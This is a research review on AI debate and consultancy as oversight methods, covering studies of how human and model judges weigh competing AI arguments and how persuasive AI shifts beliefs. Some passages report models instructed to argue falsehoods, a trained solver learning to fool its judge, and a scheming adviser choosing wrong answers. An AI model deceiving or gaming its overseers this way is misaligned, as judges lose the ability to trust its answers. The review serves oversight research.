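Mainstream judges did better with debate than with consultancy almost entirely because they were less often talked out of right answers. They switched from a wrong answer to a right one in about 15% of sessions in both formats, so an opponent apparently didn't help them find more right answers than a lone adviser did. But they switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 9% of debate sessions, compared with 23% of consultancy sessions. The size of this benefit depends heavily on how often the lone adviser is wrong, which the experiment fixed at about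 half the time.

The researchers measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Debate scored 0.231 and consultancy 0.335. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, so judges did worse than that baseline after a consultancy and only slightly better after a debate. Judges were overconfident in both formats, especially when their stated confidence was above 80%. The trained judges in the study by Khan and colleagues had been underconfident in debates.

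Sceptics in the study began almost as accurate as everyone else, so their general views did not put them far wrong on these particular claims. Despite its topic, the study therefore provides little evidence about whether debate helps people with entrenched beliefs who are confidently mistaken about a whole subject.

### One debate per person

Carro and colleagues deliberately included people who were mistaken about the whole subject in their October 2026 study. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as nuclear fusion and 3D-printed organs. They asked participants what they believed about the development in general, and recruited roughly equal numbers who were right and wrong. The final sample was 507 people from Prolific across five experiments. Each person judged only one debate or consultancy, so nobody could improve with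 practice.

One pair of statements concerns American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement is that the government banned such flights, which held back an existing market. The false one is that the government paid for exploratory research and then decided the idea was not viable. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and the rules required the copy defending the false statement to maintain that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

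In a published transcript, the debater for the truth describes Concorde, the British-French airliner that entered service in 1976. Its opponent replies that a government cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist. Anyone who remembers Concorde will recognize that this is wrong, but other participants must choose between two confident accounts without verified quotations to help them. Participants were also told not to look anything up.

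Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). Of the 92 judges, 19 changed from the wrong answer to the right one and four changed the other way. Because more than half started out wrong, random changes of mind would also have raised accuracy towards 50%. But if the 23 changes had been random, roughly 14 would have been to the right answer and 9 to the wrong one, so the debates probably helped.

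In consultancies, there was no real change in judges' accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. Confidence rose less in debates, from 58 to 68, although those judges had more reason to become confident.

Final accuracy after debate was still low, with 53 of 92 judges right. If all 92 had guessed by tossing a coin, they would have done at least that well about 9% of the time. Final accuracy was nine percentage points higher after debate than after consultancy, but with groups of this size, a gap that large could easily be chance. The evidence that debate helped comes from the change within the debate group, whose initial accuracy was unusually low.

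Carro and colleagues also asked 89 other people to judge a debate about one statement and then answer a question about a different statement on the same topic. For instance, someone who learned from the debate that supersonic airliners existed might do better on a question about an accident involving one. The study's introduction says that the benefit of debate transfers to related subtopics. But accuracy on the second question was 58.4%, which was not significantly different from chance (95% confidence interval 49% to 67%; p = 1.0 after correction for the number of tests). This result is weak evidence for transfer, though it doesn't rule it out.

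The researchers base that description on 58.4% being close to the 57.6% for people who answered about the statement they had seen debated. The confidence interval for the difference extended about 14 points in either direction, and the sample was too small to distinguish full transfer from none.

### Juries of people

Carro and colleagues also tested whether groups would judge better than individuals. To test voting, they took 216 people who had judged debates separately and afterwards sorted them into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, then counted each group's votes. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by confidence gave 45.8% before and 65.3% after. The increase from before to after was significant with both methods (p = 0.028).

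Most of that increase came from the debates, and voting added a little. In the three experiments that supplied the votes, individual judges were right about 59% of the time after the debate. If three such judges err independently, their majority is right about 63% of the time, which almost exactly matches the observed result.

In another experiment, groups of two to four people read a debate and then discussed it in a chat room for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% after reading the debate, which wasn't significant after correction, and was 62% after the discussion. In a third version, each person joined a chat with two AI models that argued for opposite answers, without knowing who or what they were talking to. Accuracy went from 50% to 54% after the debate and 57% after the chat, and neither change was significant. Discussion therefore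 had little effect, while counting independent votes takes less effort and did at least as well.

Model judges in the same study had mixed results after debates. Consultancies significantly lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy, from 84% to 77%, when it had no assigned belief. Unlike the human participants, the models mostly knew the answers already. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less well when the judge must revise an existing belief. The human judges' results only partly fit this explanation. Accuracy among people who began with the wrong general belief rose from 20% to 44%, the largest gain of any group in the single-judge experiments, although the change was not significant on its own.

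### Practised judges, ordinary readers and hidden texts

The studies differ so much that their accuracy figures are hard to compare directly:

| Study | Judges | Debaters | Without debate | After debate | After consultancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | 16 selected freelancers | Human writers | 75% | 72% | Not tested |
| Michael and colleagues | 19 debaters and researchers | Skilled humans | About 50% | 84% | 74% |
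| Michael and colleagues | The same pool | GPT-4 | About 50% | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 trained annotators | GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 online participants | GPT-4o | 63% | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | One session each, online | Claude Opus 4.5 | 41% | 58% | 49% |

Debate has produced the best results when practised judges answered questions about stories hidden from them, and the weakest when ordinary participants judged real-world facts. No study has varied the judges' experience or the type of question while holding the other fixed, so it isn't clear which matters more.

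There is some evidence that practice helps judges. Judging skill varied widely in the study by Michael and colleagues, where the two best judges got all 36 of their debates right. The Mechanical Turk workers also improved by about four percentage points between their first ten questions and their last ten, but that gain is far too small to explain why the trained annotators scored 18 and 30 points higher than the two groups of online participants.

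The material being debated probably matters more. When the debate is about a story the judge can't see, both debaters draw on the same agreed text, a program checks their quotations, and a judge with no opinion can wait to see who finds the better passage. In a public health dispute, the evidence is spread over thousands of papers, and a judge can't tell from a citation whether the source is sound or typical. Readers of the stories also agree on the answers, whereas Carro and colleagues wrote their own statements and had no domain experts check them.

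A tool for the general public would be closer to the two most recent studies, in which participants were still wrong after the debate about 30% and 42% of the time. Users might judge considerably more accurately if the tool could attach verified evidence to its arguments or if they judged debates regularly, and a developer could test both.

### Testing persuasiveness with people

The main results in these studies all compare debate with something else, so they can show that having an opponent helps, but not that a more persuasive pair of debaters helps more. The tournament of 20 debaters did find this effect, but it used model judges.

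In an earlier study by Michael and colleagues, replacing GPT-4 with skilled human debaters raised judge accuracy in debates from 78% to 84% and lowered it in consultancies from 80% to 74%. The tournament later found the same pattern, but neither change in the earlier study was statistically significant. The human debaters, who were students from a debate team, also differed from GPT-4 in much more than persuasiveness, including in how well they understood the stories.

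In an appendix, Khan and colleagues report the only direct test of whether better debaters help human judges too. People judged debates and consultancies by two weaker models, GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 and Claude 2.1 with best-of-4. With model judges, the two models had Elo ratings of −60 and 79, compared with 141 for the GPT-4-Turbo debater in the main human study. Both were less persuasive to people as consultants than GPT-4-Turbo, and people judged their debates less accurately, which supports the idea that better debaters help human judges.

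The two weaker models were 139 Elo points apart but produced very similar results with human judges. Human accuracy did change between the better of these two and GPT-4-Turbo, which were only 62 points apart. The researchers concluded that people and models differ in what persuades them. A developer who raises a debater's rating with model judges can't assume that people will find the debater more persuasive.

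The practice batches suggest that using a better model helped people, while selecting its most persuasive drafts (best-of-N) made no visible difference. The debaters in the first batch were GPT-4 models without best-of-N, and the researchers increased its use in later batches. Human accuracy in the fixed debates stayed between 86% and 92% throughout, and was 88% in the final test with best-of-16. Every batch used different questions, and the prompts changed too, so a modest effect of best-of-N could have gone unnoticed. The better model may have helped mainly by finding the right quotations.

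A convincing test would randomly assign people to debates on the same questions, with debaters at several levels of persuasiveness. The levels should come from a single model, through best-of-N sampling or training, so that the stronger debaters don't also start with more knowledge. Human rather than model verdicts should determine which debaters count as more persuasive. The same models should also argue alone as consultants, to check that the added persuasiveness is dangerous without an opponent.

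Cost is probably the main obstacle. A study would need about 325 independent verdicts at each level of persuasiveness to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 88%. Detecting a rise from 66% to 70%, which might be more realistic for public controversies, would take about 2,100 at each level. Khan and colleagues collected 519 verdicts in their test of weaker debaters, across two models and both formats.

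## Human studies of AI that presents one side or both

Researchers have far more data on a single AI system arguing one side to one person, as in consultancy, than on debates with human judges. Most of these conversations are about political opinions, which can't be marked right or wrong, so they show what makes AI persuasive but usually not whether people end up with more accurate beliefs.

### What makes a lone AI persuasive

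*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, who had more than 91,000 conversations with 19 models about 707 political issues. In each conversation, the model tried to move the participant towards an assigned opinion. The researchers compared the participant's agreement with that opinion, on a 100-point scale, with the agreement of people who had not had a persuasive conversation. They also used a model to check the accuracy of 466,769 claims, after confirming on a sample that its ratings largely agreed with those of professional fact-checkers.

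The researchers tried eight persuasion strategies. The most effective, an instruction to give facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction, and tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and the number of such claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the experimental conditions.

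Most of the methods that raised persuasion also lowered accuracy:

| Change to the model | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of claims rated accurate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 points | −16 points (March 2025 GPT-4o) |
| Picking the most persuasive of at least 12 replies (Llama models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
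| Training on successful conversations (Llama models) | No significant change | +4.9 points |

The second row is a form of best-of-N in which the scoring model was trained on how much earlier conversations had changed people's minds. This method lowered accuracy slightly. The instruction to use facts and whatever OpenAI changed between the two versions of GPT-4o lowered it more.

The false claims were probably a by-product, not the source of the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model pushed to produce many facts seems to run out of accurate ones. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would produce 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in the average condition. The listener would hear about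 three times as many accurate claims and seven or eight times as many inaccurate ones.

*Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) found similar results for elections. A model argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump during the 2024 American campaign. In the version that the journal's referees reviewed, which had more than 2,000 participants, conversations moved candidate preferences by two or three points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. The model made more inaccurate claims when arguing for Trump, but accuracy did not predict how persuasive a conversation was.

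### Experts lose to the volume of claims

Human experts may not be a reliable check on a persuasive AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for cash prizes. The AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

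The AI wrote replies of almost 300 words in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its advantage over debaters who had practised against it disappeared. Across all the groups of persuaders, human and AI, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

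Listeners could barely tell when a persuader was being inaccurate. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate hardly correlated (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. This is the best argument in these studies for giving a persuasive model an opponent, since an informed opponent could catch errors that the audience misses. But the audience still has to believe the correction, and a person who can't recognise a false claim may not recognise a false rebuttal either. In the debates about hidden stories, a program that checked quotations helped with that problem.

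When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### A lone adviser on questions with right answers

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy. In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 difficult two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to defend and allowed it to use false information.

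In the first four conversations, the model defended the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. The students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth, the model always argued against the student's answer to a question the student had been unsure about. Because about half the students had started with the right answer, the model was right about half the time, as in consultancy.

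The model persuaded 76% of students when it defended the right answer and 82% when it defended the wrong one, a difference that could easily be chance. With these rates, the formula for judge accuracy in consultancy gives 47%, which is what Jones and colleagues observed. Accuracy had been 51% before the conversation, but the students' average confidence on these questions rose from 21% to 76%.

Feedback helped somewhat. In the fifth conversation, a model that had been right four times in a row persuaded 95% of students, while one that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61%. In the experiments without feedback, a good track record gave the model no advantage. People rarely get prompt feedback on the questions they bring to an AI assistant, so they can't rely on experience to judge which assistant to trust.

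The students discussed questions they had felt least sure about, which made them easy to persuade. Across all four experiments, the model was more persuasive when it defended the truth, but only with people who were already confident in their answers.

### Telling a model only to inform

If persuasion is the danger, a developer might simply tell the model to inform people and not try to change their minds. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested such an instruction on conspiracy beliefs. American participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why. A model then argued against the theory over several turns, and participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time:

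| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
| --- | --- |
| Standard: persuade with reasons and evidence | 10.9 points |
| Inform instead of persuade | 11.6 points |
| Keep replies as short as possible | 13.8 points |
| Tell participants the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| Present the conversation as a debate with the AI | 11.9 points |
| Persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 points |

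Only the last version was clearly weaker than the standard one. Without evidence, the model used stories, analogies and emotional appeals, which had little effect. Costello and colleagues note that Lin and colleagues found something similar in the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, where removing factual claims made AI canvassers much less persuasive.

When instructed to inform, the model spent much less effort on building rapport but used about as much evidence as before. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, which is more than half of the standard effect. The data are consistent with the informing version having an effect anywhere from about a third smaller than the standard one to somewhat larger.

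Telling a tool only to inform probably won't make it much less persuasive, because people are persuaded mostly by the facts it presents. If it selects those facts badly or gets them wrong, it may mislead people just as effectively in a neutral tone. But a developer who wants to correct false beliefs may not need to train a model for persuasion. Skipping that training would avoid the loss of accuracy that Hackenburg and colleagues found when they selected replies for persuasiveness.

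However, the informing model in this experiment argued only against conspiracy theories, and the evidence contradicts many popular ones. Costello and colleagues measured confidence in a belief but didn't score each theory as true or false. They also didn't test what happens when a model told to inform presents selected facts to support a false claim.

Shortening the AI's replies halved the number of words and cut the number of claims by a third without detectably weakening the effect on conspiracy beliefs, but limiting the AI's length and speed in political conversations reduced its effect by about four points. The results may differ because the political limit was more severe, removing about two thirds of the claims, or because a four-point loss could have gone unnoticed in the conspiracy experiment. A few well-chosen facts may also be enough when a person has just explained exactly why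 they believe something.

Calling the conversation a debate made no detectable difference, but the debate was between a person and one AI, with no second AI to correct it. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) also had people argue with a chatbot, in either a combative or a collaborative style. When the 527 American participants defended their own views, the style had no significant effect on how much the conversation reduced their hostility towards people who disagreed. When they had to argue against their own views, the collaborative style worked better. The study measured attitudes and empathy, not accuracy.

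### Chatbots that present both sides

A balanced presentation sets out the case for each side without having advocates compete. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared a balanced chatbot with one that always disagreed with the user and one that always agreed. The 83 participants discussed whether economic growth helps protect the environment. The researchers chose this question partly because it has no definite answer, which meant they could measure attitudes, trust and conduct but not accuracy.

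After talking to the opposing chatbot, 59% of participants changed their stance, compared with 31% for the balanced chatbot and 33% for the agreeing one. Becoming unsure counted as a change. The difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was significant, but would not remain so after a strict correction for comparing three groups. The paper is inconsistent about whether the opposing chatbot also differed significantly from the agreeing one. Its counts, 16 of 27 people against 9 of 27, give a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

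Surprisingly, a third of the people who heard only agreement changed their stance. Some of these changes may be noise in how people answered the question, but the study had no group without a chatbot to measure how much. The balanced chatbot may therefore have changed hardly any minds.

Participants nevertheless trusted the balanced chatbot most, giving it 5.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.2 for the agreeing chatbot and 4.6 for the opposing one. Song and colleagues also measured behavior by having each participant discuss the same question with a research assistant who disagreed with them. People expressed agreement in 49% of exchanges if they had talked to the agreeing chatbot and 31% if they had talked to the opposing one. The balanced group, at 39%, did not differ significantly from either.

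Some participants found the opposing chatbot unreliable because it switched sides whenever they did. The researchers suggest using several chatbots, each with a fixed viewpoint. This setup would come close to debate if the chatbots could also answer each other.

*Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots* (Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that presented both sides of climate change, a subject on which the evidence favors one side. The chatbot offered eight headlines. Four reflected mainstream science and four took an alternative view, including two that described secret plots. Users chose at least four and read a summary of each. The first study compared 84 Americans who strongly believed in conspiracy theories in general with 93 who did not. The second, with 58 participants, compared people with strong and weak beliefs in climate conspiracies.

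In both studies, conspiracy believers trusted the chatbot more than the other participants did and were more willing to use it again, although the researchers had expected them to trust it less. *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* (Dolan, 2026) reports that both groups in the first study read similar numbers of mainstream and alternative articles, but believers spent significantly less time on the mainstream ones. The studies measured trust, attitudes towards the chatbot and some reading behaviour, but not whether participants' views of the climate became more accurate.

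### False balance

The researchers suspect that believers liked the chatbot because it put their views on an equal footing with mainstream science. Dubey told Dolan that this could also create a false equivalence and legitimise misinformation. Journalists use the term false balance for giving equal space to sides with unequal evidence, which can lend support to a false claim. A reader who can't examine the evidence may judge its strength by how much space each side gets. Showing four headlines for each side suggests that the question is open, even if every summary is accurate.

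The persuasion studies suggest another way this could happen. If people respond to the number of claims and can't tell which are accurate, two sides with equally many claims should be about equally persuasive. Someone who started with the right belief would then move towards the middle. Giving each side space in proportion to its evidence would help, but the developer would first have to know how strong each side's evidence is.

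Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, measured what balance does to accuracy. They asked 80 people to decide whether difficult claims based on Wikipedia were true. Some saw an explanation from GPT-3.5 that gave its own verdict, which was right for 78% of the claims. Others saw two explanations from the same model, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false. The researchers split people's accuracy by whether the model's single explanation had given the right verdict:

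| What people saw | Accuracy when the single explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| The single explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Showing people both sides made the model's mistakes less likely to mislead them, but also led some of them away from right answers. On these figures, the two formats give equal accuracy when the model is right about 60% of the time. When the model is right 50% of the time, as in consultancy, people are 65% accurate after seeing both sides and 61% accurate after seeing one. When it is right 90% of the time, they are 71% accurate with both sides and 82% with one. The exact point of equal accuracy is uncertain because each format had only 16 participants, and the calculation assumes that people would respond in the same way to a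 more accurate model.

A second explanation, like an opponent in a debate, helps most where the model is unreliable and does the most harm on settled questions, where a good model is rarely wrong. Users may not know which kind of question they are asking.

People in this experiment also benefited when GPT-3.5 failed to argue for the side it was assigned. In 27% of the reasons they gave for judgements based on both explanations, they said that the two sides had reached the same answer. A more persuasive model would remove that clue. Its better arguments for the right answer might make up for its loss, but Si and colleagues didn't vary the model's persuasiveness.

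### What rebuttal could change

One false claim in the experiment was that Joe Torre, who managed the New York Yankees, had the third most wins of any manager in baseball history. The explanation in favour repeated this, and the explanation against ranked him fifth. Both cited Wikipedia. Someone who saw only the two explanations had no good way to choose between them, and some participants believed the wrong one.

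Debate could also produce false balance, because it gives both sides equal space even when one is plainly wrong. But a debater can point out that the other side's evidence is weak, unrepresentative or invented. In the Torre example, the debater with the right answer could ask its opponent to quote the passage that says "third", and a quotation checker would show that there was none. The judge also has to pick a winner, whereas a balanced chatbot can leave its user thinking that both sides have a point.

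Rebuttal won't always be enough to show a judge who is right. One debater can say that four articles don't fairly represent thousands of studies and the other can deny it, and a quotation checker can't settle the matter. Rahman et al. and Carro et al. found that people became more accurate after debates about real-world facts, but neither study included a balanced presentation without rebuttal. Comparing debate with double consultancy, in which neither advocate sees the other's case, tests more directly what rebuttal adds.

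### Do opposing messages cancel out?

Political scientists studied competing messages long before chatbots existed. Their experiments use frames, which present an issue in a way that emphasises one consideration over others. For example, a question about whether to allow a hate group's rally can emphasise free speech or the risk of violence.

Sniderman and Theriault (2004), in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, showed people one frame or two opposing ones. A single frame moved opinion in the direction it favored. When people saw both, the effects largely cancelled, and people's answers followed their existing values more closely. This is reassuring about manipulation but less helpful for factual questions, because a person who began with a false belief is likely to keep it if the messages cancel.

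Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, added frames of different strengths. They measured strength by asking other people how persuasive each frame was. Two strong opposing frames tended to cancel out. When a strong frame met a weak one, the strong one had more influence, and repeating the weak one made little difference. The ratings measured persuasiveness, not truth, and the policy questions in both studies had no correct answers.

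Together, these results suggest that adding an opponent protects people from one-sided influence, but leads them to the truth only if the true side has the stronger message. GPT-4.5 had no measurable version of this correct-side advantage in its conversations with the students. Having two such advisers argue against each other might return people to their original beliefs without making them more accurate, unless rebuttal gave the true side an advantage it lacked alone.

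### Two AI persuaders in one conversation

Outside the debate studies, no experiment seems to have had two AI persuaders argue opposite sides in conversation with the same person and measured whether that person reached the correct answer. Si and colleagues come close, but their participants read fixed explanations and couldn't ask either side a question.

*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) put Japanese participants in a single conversation with two AI agents. One agent encouraged the participant to do something, and the other objected to what the first had just said. As the title indicates, people tended to follow when the second agent was persuaded. The study was about conformity and measured persuasion rather than accuracy.

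That result points to a risk for any tool that relies on an opponent. If the same company supplies both agents, it could train the opponent to raise weak objections and then concede. The contest would look fair to a user, who might trust the winner more than a lone adviser. Debate reduces this risk by rewarding each side only for winning, but a user can't tell from the conversation how the company trained the agents.

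## Comparisons that isolate what the contest adds

Debate differs from consultancy in several ways. The judge hears a case for each answer, the debaters can rebut each other, and one of them always argues for the correct answer, while a consultant argues for the wrong one half the time. In the most successful experiments, the debaters could also back their claims with checked quotations. A developer could provide some of these features without a debate, so it matters which ones make judges more accurate.

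### Hearing both sides without rebuttal

Arnesen and colleagues came closest to separating these effects. Their judge, which couldn't see the QuALITY stories, received the arguments in four formats. These are its accuracies, averaged over models at different stages of training:

| Format | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consultancy | One case, for an assigned answer | 68% |
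| Ensembled consultancy | A case for each answer on separate occasions, averaging the two verdicts | 72% |
| Double consultancy | A case for each answer, side by side | 75% |
| Debate | A case for each answer, then replies | 77% |

Ensembled consultancy helps because it cancels out a judge's habit of agreeing with whoever is speaking. Suppose a judge gives answer A an 80% chance after hearing the case for A, and answer B a 70% chance after hearing the case for B. In ordinary consultancy, this judge accepts whichever answer the consultant was randomly assigned to defend. Averaging the judge's probabilities from the two cases gives A a 55% chance, so the judge picks A.

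Giving the judge both cases therefore accounted for seven of the nine points between consultancy and debate. The other two probably didn't come from rebuttal, because the judge was just as accurate when Arnesen and colleagues cut debates to a single turn with no replies. They suspect those two points came from training, in which only the debaters had faced an opponent. Judge accuracy also rose during training in debate but not in double consultancy. An opponent may be more useful for training a model than for informing a judge who reads the finished transcript.

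The debaters in that experiment were small models that often rebutted badly, so rebuttal might matter more with better debaters. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested two pairs of much stronger models: GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. It used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which the two models in a pair disagreed and one was right. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, answered only about 20% of these questions correctly on their own. Their accuracy rose to 57.0% with double consultancy but only to 49.2% with five rounds of debate, no better than choosing at random between the two models' answers.

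Much of that shortfall came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. On these, the judges averaged about 38% after debates and 55% after double consultancy, so the rebuttals seem to have misled them. On graduate-level science questions with GPT-4o-mini as judge, accuracy was two or three points higher after debate than after double consultancy. Whether rebuttal helps or confuses a judge may depend on whether the judge can follow it. Results from the training studies were also mixed. Rebuttals helped in some of Kenton and colleagues' 2026 runs and some of Gould and colleagues' tasks, but not in others.

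### Quotations without arguments

Khan and colleagues tested how much of the benefit came from checked evidence. GPT-4-Turbo argued and judged in three versions of both debate and consultancy, in which the advocates could only quote the story, only argue about it, or do both. In both formats, the judge did worst with arguments alone and best with quotations alone.

Khan and colleagues concluded that any free writing made advocates for wrong answers more persuasive, presumably because it lets them explain away what the quotations mean.

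The pattern also appeared in consultancy, so checked quotations evidently help a judge even without an opponent. Some of debate's success on QuALITY is therefore due to the quotation checker. But checked quotations can't fully replace an opponent, because a lone consultant can still quote selectively, as the one in the freight-pilot example did.

More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, but giving debaters more room to persuade in their own words made the judge less accurate. Both results make sense if the best debaters won mainly by finding better quotations. In that case, a developer might want to keep a model's skill at finding evidence and limit how much it can say about it.

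It isn't clear that quotations without arguments would work for human judges. Khan and colleagues didn't test this, and they kept the arguments in their main experiments because a list of bare quotations is unnatural to read. There is some evidence that it would work, because in Parrish and colleagues' first study, excerpts from the story helped people and adding arguments to the excerpts did not.

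### A lone adviser that chooses its own answer

Consultancy is a weak baseline because its adviser must defend a false answer half the time. In *Open consultancy*, Roger argued that researchers should instead compare debate with an adviser that picks its own side, even if they suspect the adviser of scheming against them. During training, the model chooses and justifies an answer, and its reward is the probability the judge assigns to that answer being right. On new questions, the developer uses whatever answer the model picks. If true answers are easier to argue for, a model that optimizes only for the judge's approval will learn to pick them.

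Roger thought letting a trained adviser choose which side to argue could sometimes beat debate. Suppose a judge scores arguments out of 100, with arguments for the correct answer averaging 51 and those for the wrong one averaging 49, and each score varies randomly by about 10 points. In a single debate, the better side wins only about 56% of the time, because the random variation is much larger than the difference in averages. But an adviser trained on thousands of questions can learn that the correct side scores slightly higher on average, and will then always choose it. The example assumes that putting the arguments next to each other doesn't change how convincing they are.

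The scheme also works only if the truth is easier to argue for than falsehood. If the judge finds both equally convincing, an adviser assigned a side leaves the judge at 50% accuracy, but a scheming adviser free to choose its side could argue for the wrong answer every time. This is a concern because GPT-4.5 was about equally good at persuading unsure students of right and wrong answers. The lone solver in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 study, whose training closely resembled Roger's proposal, eventually learned to fool its judge.

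One reply to *Open consultancy* objected that a judge might accept either a plausible proof that the square root of 3 is rational or a proof that it is irrational, and would notice that one was better only by comparing them. On this view, a developer can't assume that an argument will be as convincing in one format as it is in another.

In another reply, a researcher who had used the coin flip in consultancy experiments defended it as a measurement tool. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by always agreeing with it, so the score doesn't show whether the judge can supervise the model. Starting both formats from even odds makes it easier to see how much the judge learned. The researcher never meant the coin flip as a way to get answers in practice, and said that a fair comparison for open consultancy would be a debate in which the trained model also chooses its answer.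 Roger accepted that the coin flip was reasonable for the narrower purpose of measurement.

The choice of baseline makes a big difference to what the human studies imply for ordinary AI assistants. In the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, judges ended up with the right answer in 84% of sessions with a correct consultant and 37% of sessions with an incorrect one. If an adviser is right a share p of the time, and judges respond to it in the same way, they should be right this often:

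0.84p + 0.37(1 − p)

Rahman and colleagues did not do this calculation, but the counts they published make it possible. It can be set against their result for debate, after which judges were right 70.1% of the time:

| How often the adviser is right | Judges with the lone adviser | Someone who accepts every answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 61% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 75% | 80% |
| 90% | 79% | 90% |

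An adviser that was right about 70% of the time would therefore do as well as debate, and a more accurate one would do better. The break-even accuracy is about 74% for judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 63% for sceptics, who were better at resisting incorrect consultants. These figures are rough, because sampling error alone could put the overall break-even accuracy anywhere from about 58% to 83%, even if every session is treated as independent.

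People might also treat an adviser differently if they knew its record. Someone who had learned to trust a 90% accurate adviser would presumably accept more of its answers, both right and wrong. The last column shows that this would be a good policy on average. When the adviser is more than 70% accurate, judges would do better to accept every answer, because they reject too many correct ones when they rely on their own scrutiny.

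This weakens the case for adding an opponent to a reliable assistant, but it has little bearing on the worst case the coin flip simulates, where nobody can check how reliable the model is.

### When a critic is worth hearing

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compared open consultancy with proposer-critic debate on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require finding the rule behind a set of coloured grids. Copies of one model served as solver and critic, and a weaker model judged the solutions.

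The researchers scored the judge's verdicts by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge handles correct solutions and how well it handles incorrect ones. As with the Matthews coefficient, a judge that accepts everything scores badly, so a gain on this measure isn't the same as a gain in judge accuracy. The last two columns of the table give the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it had checked the solution for itself, based on a sample in most cases:

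| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from the critic | Judge checked without critic | Judge checked with critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
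| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The two conditions for success, a critic that outperforms the judge and a judge that keeps checking, both held in the first three pairings and both failed in the last two. In all five pairings, a model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage alone wasn't enough. Because there were only five pairings and the two conditions always held or failed together, the experiment can't show which condition matters more, or whether both reflect more capable models.

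The 14-point gain on programming also depended on the judge's instructions and capability. The original instructions told the judge to be suspicious of the solver's defence. Simpler instructions improved the judge's verdicts on the lone solver and cut the gain from adding the critic to 7.3 points. Replacing the judge with a model as capable as the debaters cut the gain to 3.3 points, because the new judge could catch many of the mistakes without the critic.

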